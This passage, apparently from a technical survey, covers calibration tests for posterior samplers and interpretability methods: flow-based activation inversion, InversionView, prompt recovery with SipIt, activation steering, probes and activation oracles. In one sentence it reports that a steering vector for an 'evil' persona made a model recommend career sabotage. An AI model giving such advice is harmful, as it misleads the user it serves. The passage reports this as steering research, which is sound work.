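A flow with a Gaussian base allows a test that needs less computation. The flow maps the true value x to z = f(x; h). If q(x|h) is the true posterior, z is a draw from a standard normal in d dimensions, so |z|² follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Glüsenkamp counts how often |z|² falls below the 90% point of that distribution, which should be about 90% of the time if the posterior is calibrated. The test takes one pass per pair and no sampling, and it works for posteriors of any shape because the flow maps balls in the base space to regions that fit the posterior.

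Suppose the true posterior is normal in d independent dimensions, and the flow has the right mean but understates every standard deviation by 20%. Each coordinate of z then has a standard deviation of 1/0.8 = 1.25 instead of 1, so |z|² is on average 1.56 times as large as it should be. In one dimension, the stated 90% region extends 1.645 × 0.8 = 1.316 true standard deviations from the mean and covers 81% of true values. In 100 dimensions, the 90% point of the chi-squared distribution is 118.5, but |z|² averages 156, so the region covers about 3% of true values.

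| Dimensions | Coverage of the 90% region, standard deviation 20% too small | Coverage, standard deviation 1% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 90% |
| 2 | 77% | 90% |
| 10 | 58% | 89% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 2,048 | practically 0% | 74% |

With a 20% error, each coordinate on its own still has 81% coverage in all of these cases. How much this error matters depends on the question. Someone who wants one property of x should test that property, because a joint region over thousands of coordinates is far too strict a test for it. The error is serious if the whole vector needs to lie in the region, because it almost never will.

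The squared norm does not depend on direction. In one dimension, all true values could lie above the posterior median and |z| could still have exactly the right distribution. A rank histogram would show the problem because its lower half would be empty.

### Classifier tests, overall and local

A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell samples of q(x|h) from samples of the true posterior at the same h. If even the best possible classifier is right only half the time, the two distributions are equal. The classifier can learn whatever difference is present, but the test needs samples from the true posterior, which are normally what one is trying to get.

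Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, remove that requirement:

1. Take pairs (x, h) from the joint distribution and label them 1.
2. For each h, replace x with a sample from q(x|h) and label the new pair 0.
3. Train a classifier that reads both x and h and outputs the probability of label 1.
4. For an observation of interest, draw fresh samples from q(x|h) and average the squared difference between the classifier's probability and 1/2.
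5. Retrain on shuffled labels many times to find out how large this average gets by chance.

The best classifier outputs p(x|h)/(p(x|h) + q(x|h)), which is 1/2 for all x exactly when the posterior at that h is correct. One classifier therefore works for all observations. For a flow, the classifier can instead compare the mapped true values z with standard normal noise. The classifiers for step 5 then don't depend on the flow, so one can train them once and reuse them.

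Linhart and colleagues trained a flow on 50,000 simulations from a model of brain signals to infer four parameters from a time series of 1,024 values, and tested it on 10,000 more. Simulation-based calibration on each parameter detected no problem. Highest-density coverage showed that the flow was miscalibrated on average, and the local test showed that its errors grew as one parameter moved from the middle of its range toward the edges.

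A weak classifier also outputs values near 1/2, so a miscalibrated sampler can appear to pass the test. On a benchmark where each observation has eight numbers, the local statistic fell much faster with more training data than the version with access to true posterior samples did. Linhart and colleagues suspect that the larger observation space made the classifier harder to train.

*Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) uses regression for the same purpose. For each test pair, the method computes the fraction of the stated probability that lies below the true value. It then trains a regression model to predict from h the probability that this fraction is below a given level. If the posterior is correct, the predicted probability equals the level at every h. Repeating the regression with uniform random numbers in place of the fractions shows how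 far the prediction can differ from the level by chance.

### How often samplers fail

Hermans and colleagues ran the largest of these checks on simulation-based inference, which infers a simulator's parameters from its output. They tested conditional flows, classifiers that estimate likelihood ratios, versions of both that focus their simulations on one observation, learned likelihoods, and two older methods that keep the parameters whose simulated output resembles the observation.

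The seven benchmarks included an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that learn one sampler for all observations, five samplers were trained at each size, and highest-density coverage was measured on at least 5,000 new pairs, at levels from 5% to 95%. Methods that fit one posterior at a time had to be refit for each of 300 observations. Computation averaged about 200 processor-days per method for the first group and 2,800 for the second.

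Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations and for methods that fit one posterior at a time, even though those methods are meant to save simulations. More simulations helped but did not guarantee calibration. The benchmarks had at most three unknown parameters, and Hermans and colleagues expected similar or worse behaviour with more. The arithmetic of the 20% example supports that expectation for joint regions. The study predates score-based samplers in this field, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes, so it does not show how diffusion models would have performed.

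Hermans and colleagues regard overconfidence as much worse than underconfidence, because a region that is too small can exclude the true value, while one that is too large only fails to exclude some false ones. A classifier two-sample test doesn't distinguish between the two errors, and in their illustration it gave an overconfident and an underconfident posterior the same score. Preferring underconfidence to overconfidence makes sense for ruling out hypotheses, but the sampler that returns the prior also meets this standard, so they want a measure of information as well.

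### Repairs

Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of five separately trained samplers consistently gave higher coverage than the average single sampler, although some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each member on a random resample of the data helped less reliably, perhaps because each member then had fewer distinct examples to train on.

Averaging helps because the variance of a mixture is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1, and many members each have a standard deviation of 0.8, with means scattered around the correct mean with a standard deviation of 0.6. The mixture then has the correct variance, 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Averaging does not remove errors that all members share.

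Another remedy is to relabel the regions. In the one-dimensional example, the region labelled 96% covers 90% of true values, so it can be relabelled 90%. In 100 dimensions, the region that covers 90% has a label above 99.9999%. Estimating a region that large from samples would take millions of draws, but with a flow one only needs the 90th percentile of |z|² over the test pairs.

Temperature scaling changes the distribution itself with one fitted number, T. A classifier divides its raw scores by T before converting them to probabilities. The counterpart for a flow is to multiply the base noise by T. Maximizing the likelihood on held-out pairs sets T² to the average of |z|²/d. In the 20% example this average is 1.56, so T is 1.25, and the correction is exact in any number of dimensions.

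A single number T cannot correct a flow that is too narrow near the centre and too wide in the tails. Dheur and Ben Taieb's latent recalibration replaces T with a curve. The method computes the norm |z| for each calibration pair and estimates the distribution of these norms. It then stretches or shrinks each base draw along its own direction, so that a draw at the 70th percentile of the theoretical norms, for example, moves to the 70th percentile of the observed norms. If the curve is smooth, the Jacobian determinant of this rescaling has a simple formula, so the recalibrated flow's density can still be computed exactly.

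With n calibration pairs and a step-function estimate of the distribution, average coverage is within 1/(n + 1) of every nominal level. For 999 pairs, this margin is 0.1 percentage points. A density requires a smoothed estimate, which widens the margin.

Dheur and Ben Taieb tested the method on 29 tabular datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. They measured miscalibration as the average gap between stated and actual coverage of the base-space regions, which is at most 0.5. This gap reached 0.3 before the repair and consistently fell after it, and the log-likelihood improved on most datasets. They also repaired a TARFlow model of animal faces with 196,608 numbers per image. On test images with the same noise as in training, the gap fell from 0.474 to 0.009, while the loss fell only from 5.477 to 5.465 bits per number. A nearly maximal calibration error therefore barely affected the likelihood. This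 is plausible because, in so many dimensions, a 1% error in scale moves the norm by about six standard deviations. They reused validation or training data for calibration in these experiments, so the formal guarantee does not apply.

Recalibration applies the same curve to every observation, so it corrects the flow only on average. If a flow is too narrow for some observations and too wide for others, the errors can cancel in the pooled norms but remain in the individual posteriors. Recalibration also doesn't change a flow that returns the prior, because its norms are already right.

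### Pairs for hidden quantities

All of these tests and fitted corrections require pairs of a true value and an observation. When the unknown is the input and the observation is an activation, generating 10,000 pairs takes only 10,000 runs of the network, and the results hold for the distribution the inputs came from.

The ranked quantity can also depend on the observation. One such quantity is the distance between h and the activation the network produces on a sampled input. This distance is zero for the true input, so a sampler that ignores h fails immediately. With an exact sampler every distance is zero, and breaking the ties at random, as Modrák and colleagues do, gives uniform ranks. But a sampler that always returned the same compatible input would also pass, so this test complements the others and can't replace them.

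Calibration for a single activation is much harder to check. A vector of thousands of continuous numbers hardly ever occurs twice, so the local tests must use data from other activations. Their classifier or regression must also handle inputs with far more dimensions than those in the published examples.

For a complete activation, an 80% probability may have no meaning for a single observation. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the exact posterior given the full last-token vector is almost surely a single prompt, so any region has probability 0 or 1. A sampler that can't find that prompt with certainty can still be calibrated over a group of activations, with 80% of the regions to which it assigns 80% probability containing the true prompt. Its uncertainty then reflects the limits of its computation.

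If the unknown is a concept, the true value is a label that a person or another model has to supply. Wrong labels make a calibrated sampler look miscalibrated, and a few hundred labels may be too few to detect moderate errors. The same problems apply to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, because we can test it only on questions whose answers we know independently.

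## Sampling the inputs that could have produced an activation

Huang and colleagues define the information in an activation as whatever its compatible inputs share. Their motivating example is a network that computes nearly the same activation for "John is on leave today", "John has a cute dog" and every other sentence about John, but a different one for sentences about Mary. The sentences about John have little in common beyond their subject, so the activation encodes only that the subject is John. One can therefore find out what an unfamiliar activation encodes by sampling inputs from p(x|h) and looking for what stays the same.

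A probe can only test for a concept someone has already thought of, whereas samples can reveal one nobody expected. The informative properties are those that vary less among the samples than among inputs in general. For example, if every string a network receives contains a plus sign, every sample will contain one whatever the activation, so its presence gives no information about the activation.

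### Images with the same activation

Rombach and colleagues worked with images of 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers each. Their method avoids fitting a flow to the pixels themselves:

1. Train an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image x to a code y of 128 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from y. The code should keep everything visible in the image, including whatever the network under study discards.
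2. Run the network under study on the same images and save the activation h for each.
3. Train a conditional flow v = t(y; h), with the usual conditional loss, so that v follows a standard normal distribution whatever the value of h.
4. To interpret an activation, draw posterior samples of the code from the flow and decode each one into an image.

After successful training, v is independent of the activation h, and the two together determine the code. So v contains exactly the information in the code that the activation lacks. The encoder adds noise to each code so that the codes have a density for the flow to fit. The same autoencoder works for any number of layers and networks, which makes their samples comparable.

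One of the networks they studied was FaceNet, which turns a photograph of a face into 512 numbers that identify the person. For each of 100 photographs, they drew 250 samples at several layers. The variance among the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth, so most of the information loss happens in the deepest layers. The pose of the head varied more at deeper layers, which is desirable in face recognition. But glasses stayed in place at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet uses them to identify people. In a separate test, adding or removing glasses in an image changed FaceNet's output substantially, which supports this interpretation.

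One can also keep v fixed and change the activation h. Rombach and colleagues took a photograph of a Siamese cat and a version with tiny changes that made a classifier label it a mountain lion. They computed v from the original photograph, combined it with the activation from the altered version, and decoded the result, so any difference from the original picture came from the activation. The decoded images gradually looked more like a mountain lion from layer to layer.

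The baseline was a network trained to reconstruct the image directly from the activation, using a similar decoder. Both methods inverted AlexNet, an early image classifier, on pictures of animals. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measured image quality. An image classifier converts each real and generated picture into a feature vector, and FID is the Fréchet distance between the two sets of vectors, so lower is better.

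| AlexNet layer | FID, conditional flow | FID, direct reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 (last convolutional layer) | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| fc6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| fc8 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output (class probabilities) | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods are close in the earlier layers, and at fc6 the difference is within the stated uncertainty of 0.7. At the output, direct reconstruction fails completely. This is probably because many different wolf photographs give almost the same class probabilities, so a deterministic network has to return almost the same picture for all of them, while the flow can return a different wolf for each v.

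FID pools the samples for all activations and compares the whole collection with real images. A sampler that ignored h and returned random animal photographs would get an almost perfect score. The table therefore shows that the flow's samples look natural, but not that they match their activations. None of the four steps ensures that running the network on a decoded image reproduces h, although this would be easy to check.

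### Translating activations into named concepts

A person still has to look at the samples and name what varies. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) trains a second flow to do part of this work. The flow maps an activation to a vector of the same length and divides that vector into groups of numbers, called factors. Each factor stands for one concept, such as "digit" or "colour", except for a residual factor that holds everything else.

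Pairs of images define the concepts. For "digit", each pair shows the same digit in different colours and styles. Training assumes that all factors are standard normal, that the digit factor is correlated within such a pair, and that the other factors are independent between the two images. Let a and b be the values of one component of the digit factor in the two images. With a correlation of 0.9, which Rombach and colleagues used in their version, the loss contains the term (b − 0.9a)²/0.19. If a = 1, this term is 0.05 for b = 1 and 19 for b = −1, so the flow learns to move whatever the images share into that factor. The Jacobian determinant keeps the flow from shrinking the factor to zero.

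If nobody has labelled pairs for a concept, two sketches can be enough to define it. For "roundness", for example, a user supplies one sketch with round curves and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer algorithm redraws the training images in both styles.

The map is invertible, so one can change a single factor, convert the result back to an activation and run the rest of the network on it. Esser and colleagues did this with a coloured-digit classifier that was about 97% accurate. Random changes to the digit factor changed the predicted class, while changes to the colour factor hardly affected it. A larger classifier of animal faces, with activations of 2,048 numbers, was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness.

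Rombach and colleagues applied the concept flow to the autoencoder's code instead of the activation, so that it also covers discarded concepts. To measure how much of a concept the activation determines, they held v fixed, let h vary across images, and divided the resulting variance of the concept's factor by its total variance. For a small digit classifier after 4,000 training steps, the activation accounted for 2.6% of the variance in the digit factor and 38% of the variance in background colour. After 36,000 steps, it accounted for 36% of the variance in the digit factor and 2.8% in background colour. The network had learned to discard colour well before its final layer, although nothing in its task required this.

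Each factor reflects whatever the images happen to have in common. Esser and colleagues found a "beard" direction by averaging examples, without pairs. When they moved faces in that direction, several also changed gender, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the photographs. A factor also gives a position, not the probability that the image shows the concept.

### Reading language-model activations with InversionView

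Text is harder to sample than images because one can't move smoothly from one string to another. Huang and colleagues' method, InversionView, samples inputs with a second language model, called the decoder. The decoder receives an activation and a label for its location in the network, and learns to generate the input one token at a time. For small models, the decoder is a two-layer transformer that can attend to the activation as if it were an extra token.

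To decide whether a sample belongs to the preimage, Huang and colleagues run the original network on it and compare the resulting activation h′ with h. They measure the distance as |h′ − h|/|h| and usually set the tolerance ε to 0.1. Dividing by |h| matters because activations differ in size between layers. For attention heads in GPT-2, they use the angle between the vectors instead.

Every sample goes through this check, so a poor decoder can't put an incompatible input into the preimage. The rejected samples are also useful because they show which changes the activation is sensitive to.

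In the letter-counting network, the preimages showed where the count appears and where the letter's identity fades. Huang and colleagues tested this account by changing one letter of the string and copying activations from the changed run into the original one. Replacing the output of the first layer's attention head at the target letter had the full effect on the predicted count. Replacing the second layer's output at the colon afterwards added almost nothing, as expected if the colon only passes the count along.

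The method also explained the mistakes of a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, which got 98% of the answers right. Its preimages showed that the network does not reliably allow for a carry from the ones place when it predicts the first digit of the answer. This matters only when the tens digits sum to nine, and it accounted for all of the network's errors. In GPT-2 Small, the samples agreed with an earlier analysis for 23 of 26 attention heads. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

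A decoder can mislead if it never produces some of the compatible inputs. If it only wrote strings that begin with 9, one might conclude that the activation encodes a 9. Huang and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because the loss is high on any input the decoder considers unlikely. They also checked for it in the addition task, which has only 900 × 900 = 810,000 possible inputs. For eight randomly chosen activations, they computed every input's distance from the activation and its probability under the decoder. No input close to the activation had an unusually low probability. Inputs near the edge of the preimage sometimes did, and raising the sampling temperature or adding noise to the activation reduced the problem. Checking every input is impossible for larger models, so they constructed inputs that contradicted their interpretation and found that these always lay outside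 the preimage.

### If every prompt has its own activation

There is a serious objection to describing the inputs behind a language-model activation by a spread-out distribution:

1. Different prompts give different activations.
2. The observer knows the whole activation exactly, and knows the network's weights.
3. The network is deterministic, so the probability that a given prompt produces this activation is either 1 or 0.
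4. The posterior is proportional to the prior times this probability, so a single prompt receives all of it.
5. If a posterior includes several prompts, its spread must come from outside the network, for instance from a noise level or tolerance that the researcher chose.

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supports the first premise. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that language models are not invertible over arbitrary inputs, because attention and normalization are not one-to-one, but are invertible when the inputs are restricted to actual language.

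Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that one can find the prompt, at least if the activations at every position are available. Their algorithm, SipIt, works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the model's activation matches the observed one. It uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. They left efficient recovery from the last-token activation alone to future work, so some of the spread in the outputs of a decoder that receives only this activation may come from limited computation.

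The argument is much weaker for image classifiers. FaceNet reduces 49,152 numbers to 512, and no continuous function can do this and give every input a different output. Many classifiers also replace negative values with zero, which merges whole regions of inputs, as in the toy unit. The variety among images with the same activation is therefore a real property of the classifier.

In language models, the assumed noise can strongly affect which prompts seem likely to have produced an activation. Suppose two prompts are equally likely before we observe the activation. Prompt A's activation matches the observed one exactly, and prompt B's is at a squared distance of 1. If we assume Gaussian noise of width σ in every direction, a prompt at squared distance d² has a likelihood proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)), so the odds in favour of A are exp(1/(2σ²)).

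| Noise width σ | Odds for A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 to 1 | 99.9996% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

The network, the prompts and the activation are the same in every row. A hard tolerance has a similar effect: A's probability is 50% if ε is at least 1 and 100% if it is smaller. A's probability also depends on the number of alternatives. At σ = 0.2, about 270,000 prompts at squared distance 1 would together be as probable as A, and a few free tokens can produce far more prompts than that.

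### How precisely later layers read an activation

One can reply that later layers don't process activations with infinite precision either. If two prompts give different activations but every later layer responds to them in the same way, a description of what the activation encodes should ignore the difference. The noise level would then be a measurable property of the network.

Rounding error in computer arithmetic is too small to justify the tolerances in use. Many language models run in a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, and rounding to this format moves a typical activation by about 0.2% of its length, while InversionView's usual tolerance is 10%. In the earlier experiments by von Strauss, even rounding activations to 4 bits left only a modest number of prompts with identical activations.

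Counting gives a similar answer. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible activations, so some of them must produce the same activation. Most of these prompts are gibberish, and ordinary text would have to be much longer to guarantee a shared activation.

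Later layers can also be insensitive to differences that survive rounding. Huang and colleagues found a clear case in the addition network. After the first layer, the activations at the plus sign differ slightly depending on the digits before it, and the nearest samples to one such activation nearly all began with the same two digits. The activation therefore contained information about those digits, but later layers made almost no use of it, as the reply predicts. No two inputs gave activations more than 0.018 apart at this point, and replacing the activation with its average over all test inputs had practically no effect on the network's predictions.

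A fixed tolerance fails on the letter-counting network. Just before the component that separates strings with three occurrences from strings with four, both fall within the tolerance of 0.1, so the count does not appear to be sharply encoded. But the network still counts correctly more than 99% of the time, so that component must respond to differences that the tolerance ignores.

The reply gives a good reason to use some tolerance, but no single number is right for every layer. The direction of a difference matters as well as its size. Suppose the next layer computes 10·h1 + 0.01·h2, and the result effectively has noise of width 1. If A and B differ by 1 in h1, their results differ by 10 and the odds between them are about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. If they differ by 1 in h2, the odds are 1.00005 to 1. Noise of width 1 in both h1 and h2 would instead give odds of 1.6 to 1 in either case. Huang and colleagues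 acknowledge that treating all directions equally may be a poor choice.

They also show how conclusions change with the tolerance. For one activation in the addition network, with the input 550 + 737, a tolerance below 0.009 leaves only sums in which the first number begins with 5 and the second with 7. With a somewhat larger tolerance, the two digits can swap places. Beyond 0.073, the samples share only a 5 in one of the hundreds places. Huang and colleagues regard these as descriptions of the same geometry at different levels of detail. This is correct for claims about what an activation encodes, because each preimage contains all the smaller ones, so any property shared by all its inputs also holds at smaller tolerances. But claims that an activation does not encode something can be false at the next smaller tolerance, as in the letter-counting network, and need an intervention to support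 them.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs, a technique called activation steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt could have produced the resulting activations.

Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof applies the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues to the squared distance between a steered activation and an unsteered one. It holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that makes the activation at one token exactly match another prompt's, but the two runs would almost surely differ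 at the next token.

We can't learn much from the theorem alone about how unnatural steering is, because it would also hold for a steering vector with a length of one billionth. The experiments are more informative. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, with two kinds of steering vector and ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. The steered activations were far from the activation of any token in the vocabulary.

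They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. In most cases this returned the original prompt, even when the steering was strong. For example, one prompt was a question about how to get ahead in a career quickly, and a vector for an "evil" persona made the model recommend sabotage. The nearest tokens spelled out the original question, which the unsteered model answers with ordinary career advice. SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so these tests don't rule out a closer match among longer ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a natural activation can come to a steered one.

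The exact posterior therefore doesn't exist, because every prompt has probability zero of producing the steered activation. Assuming some noise makes the posterior well defined again, but it can then strongly favour one prompt even when no prompt's activation is close to the steered one. Suppose the squared distances in the two-prompt example are 100 and 101 instead of 0 and 1. The odds depend only on the difference between them, so with σ = 0.2 they are still about 270,000 to 1 in favour of A. Samples would then show the original prompt, with no sign that anyone had steered the model. A distance check like InversionView's detects the problem if the steering vector is longer than the tolerance, because no sample then falls inside the preimage.

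### Whether the samples are calibrated

Rombach et al. and Huang et al. do not appear to have tested their samplers for calibration. Rombach et al. report FID, visual comparisons and shares of variance for their image sampler, and Huang et al. report distance checks, the completeness test and interventions for their text sampler. A sampler can do well on all of these and still give wrong probabilities.

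An overconfident flow makes a network seem to retain more information than it does, and this affects some of the published numbers. Suppose the activation and v each contribute a variance of 1 to some concept, so that the activation's true share is 50%. If the flow's spread for the part that depends on v is 20% too small, that part contributes a variance of only 0.64, and the activation's share appears to be 61%.

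The image sampler is trained to approximate the true posterior over codes, so the chi-squared test applies directly. Since v has 128 numbers, |v|² should be below 149 for about 90% of held-out images. Good coverage would apply only to the codes, since the decoder may lose or invent details.

InversionView's samples serve their purpose of showing the range of compatible inputs and suggesting hypotheses, but they are not posterior samples. Huang and colleagues raise the sampling temperature and add noise to the activation to get more varied strings. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds between two tokens, so a 90% chance of choosing one over the other falls to 75%. In their automatic setting, they also select which samples to display so that 60% to 80% lie inside the preimage where possible. Therefore, if 30 of 100 displayed strings contain the letter g, the probability that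 the input contained a g is not necessarily 30%.

The addition task could be used to directly test a version of the method that is meant to sample from a posterior. One could train the decoder on activations with added Gaussian noise of known standard deviation σ, then sample at temperature 1 without further noise or selection. If all 810,000 sums are equally likely, the exact posterior gives each a weight proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between its noiseless activation and the observed one. Comparing the decoder's probabilities with these weights would measure its error for each activation separately, which is rarely possible for a posterior sampler.

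## How sure to be that an activation encodes a concept

The simplest way to estimate p(c|h) is a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on activations. It computes a score w·h + b, with w and b fitted to labelled examples, and converts the score into the probability 1/(1 + e^−score).

The score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the two labels. An activation with a score of 1 gets a probability of 73%, and one ten times as far from the boundary gets 99.995%, even if no training example was near it. Moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the score, so an activation of 2,048 numbers can differ from the training data in 2,047 directions and still get an ordinary probability.

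With only 200 labelled activations of that size, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. The likelihood then keeps rising as w gets longer, which pushes the probe's probability for every training example toward 0 or 1. The probe's final confidence therefore depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalizes a long w. A probability of 60% may reflect a shortage of labels rather than a vague concept.

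Two measures are used to evaluate a probe's scores. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for whether a medical statement is correct, in 16 combinations of language model and language style. The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, but their average ECE was 0.341. Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores using two parameters fitted to labelled data, lowered it to 0.135. For one model, the best cutoff for calling a statement correct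 ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

### Gaussian process probes

The Gaussian process probe of Wang and colleagues, which gave the separate evidence scores for the olives, replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers. Let g(h) be the probability that the concept applies to an activation h. Before the probe is given any labels, g(h) follows a Beta(ε, ε) distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, every value is equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, most of the probability lies close to 0 or 1, which suits concepts that usually either clearly apply or clearly don't.

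A positive label at h changes the distribution of g(h) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). The strength s sets how much one label counts. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, one positive label raises the mean of g(h) from 50% to 5.1/5.2, or about 98%.

The label should also affect the estimate of g at similar activations. Wang and colleagues therefore write g as 1/(1 + e^−f) and give f a Gaussian process prior, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly normal. A kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Their kernel is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, after appending a constant 1 to each. They choose the prior for f to approximately match the Beta distribution, and the posterior then has a closed formula.

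With these settings, one positive label gives a probability of 98% at the labelled activation and 81% at an activation whose cosine with it is 0.5. At a right angle to the labelled activation, the probability stays at 50% and f keeps its full prior variance, whereas an ordinary probe has no such way to return to full uncertainty.

With this kernel, however, the probe becomes less certain when an activation's direction is unfamiliar, but not when its length is. An activation in the same direction as the labelled one but a hundred times as long has a cosine close to 1, so it still gets about 98%. An activation in the opposite direction gets about 2%, which is just as confident, although nobody has labelled anything there. Both results follow from the assumption that f is linear apart from the rescaling.

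Wang and colleagues compute two uncertainty measures besides the average of g(h), which they call the judged probability:

- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(h). It is high when the probe has narrowed g(h) down. In the example above, one label raises it from about 0 to about 3 at the labelled activation.
- Alea is the expected entropy of the label once g(h) is known. If g(h) is certainly 0.5, alea has its maximum of 0.69. If g(h) is either 0 or 1 and the probe can't tell which, the judged probability is also 0.5, but alea is 0.

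For the olives, alea was 0.63 for "fruit", close to the maximum, and 0.22 for "blicket".

Another example used the image model CoCa and a picture of a rabbit. After one positive example, also a rabbit, the judged probability was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.60, because the model represents dogs and rabbits similarly. A third example, labelled negative, lowered it to 0.37.

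The main tests used computer-generated pictures of simple objects of known colour, size and shape. About 10 labels were enough to probe for colours in a network trained on all the properties, and the Gaussian process probe did about as well as a linear one. To make a concept vague, Wang and colleagues flipped positive labels at random, so that a positive example kept its label 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They compared the probe with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the labels. When the true probability was 50%, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities with 8 or more labels, while the Gaussian process probe's predictions centred on 50% once its episteme was high.

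The probe's judged probabilities also correlated much better with the true ones. Correlation is weaker evidence than calibration, because probabilities that were all half as large as they should be would still correlate perfectly with the true ones. The probe also recognized unfamiliar inputs about as well as standard detectors, but those inputs were images of pure random noise, which are much easier to recognize than a new style of writing.

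### Calibrated probes of language models

Work on language models since 2025 has mostly kept the linear probe and calibrated its output. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained a probe on one layer of a model that forecasts events, to predict whether each forecast would turn out correct. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the model's written confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written confidence. Forecasts with a written confidence of 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those with 75% were correct only 44% of the time. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064 and 0.140, but it was still lower than the written confidence's ECE on the same questions.

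*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) probed models that grade other models' answers. The probes generally beat written confidence and repeated sampling, including on new benchmarks, but they were too cautious on an easier benchmark where the judges were usually right. A change in the base rate alone can cause this. Suppose 50% of the judgments are correct in the training data and 90% in the new data, while the distribution of probe scores stays the same among correct judgments and among incorrect ones. The odds of being correct are then nine times as high at every score, so a stated 70% should be about 95%.

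In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted a Bayesian linear regression from each layer to the next and combined features of the resulting posteriors into one uncertainty estimate for the whole model. They report consistent improvements over existing estimates, but they measure confidence in an output, not the presence of a concept.

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a reported set of labels contains the true one, even if the probe's probabilities are wrong. We set aside 99 labelled activations and give each a score for how badly its true label fits, for example 1 minus the probe's probability for that label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new activation, we report every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new activation comes from the same distribution, its true label's score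 is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 admits any label with a probability of at least 30%, so the set often contains both labels. A threshold of 0.35 requires a probability of at least 65%, so the set is sometimes empty.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to a probe for truth and treats an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. This check can miss unusual inputs if the measure of fit uses only the distance from the boundary, because a strange activation far out on one side still gets a single, confident label. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses a probe on the activations at the prompt to predict what the model will do later, and the probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. For answers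 that the model reaches after step-by-step reasoning, the probe made a prediction on 37% of the test examples on average.

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all activations. If a concept occurs in 5% of texts, a procedure that always reports "absent" has 95% coverage but never finds the concept. This procedure is analogous to the sampler that returns the prior.

The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested this on robot controllers, with a probe that raises an alarm when a task is about to fail. Its calibration method limits false alarms and certifies a minimum share of failures caught early, with at most a 10% chance that the certificate is wrong. The test covered seven false-alarm limits, from 10% to 50%, in 14 runs. On tasks the probe had not seen, which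 the theory does not cover, the limits still held in far more runs than with two conformal methods. The method abstained when the data could not support a target.

### How an activation oracle works

A probe needs labels for each concept, while an activation oracle accepts any question in words. The oracle in Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, receives the activations of a target model as follows:

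1. The target model processes a prompt. The researchers save its activations h at the last 10 tokens, at one chosen layer.
2. The oracle gets a separate prompt with the layer number, 10 placeholder tokens and a question.
3. At an early layer of the oracle, each placeholder has an activation r of its own. The researchers replace it with r + |r|·h/|h|.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

The formula rescales h to the length of r to keep the oracle's activations within their usual range. Doubling the length of h wouldn't change the oracle's input, so the oracle can't detect anything that the target model encodes only in h's length.

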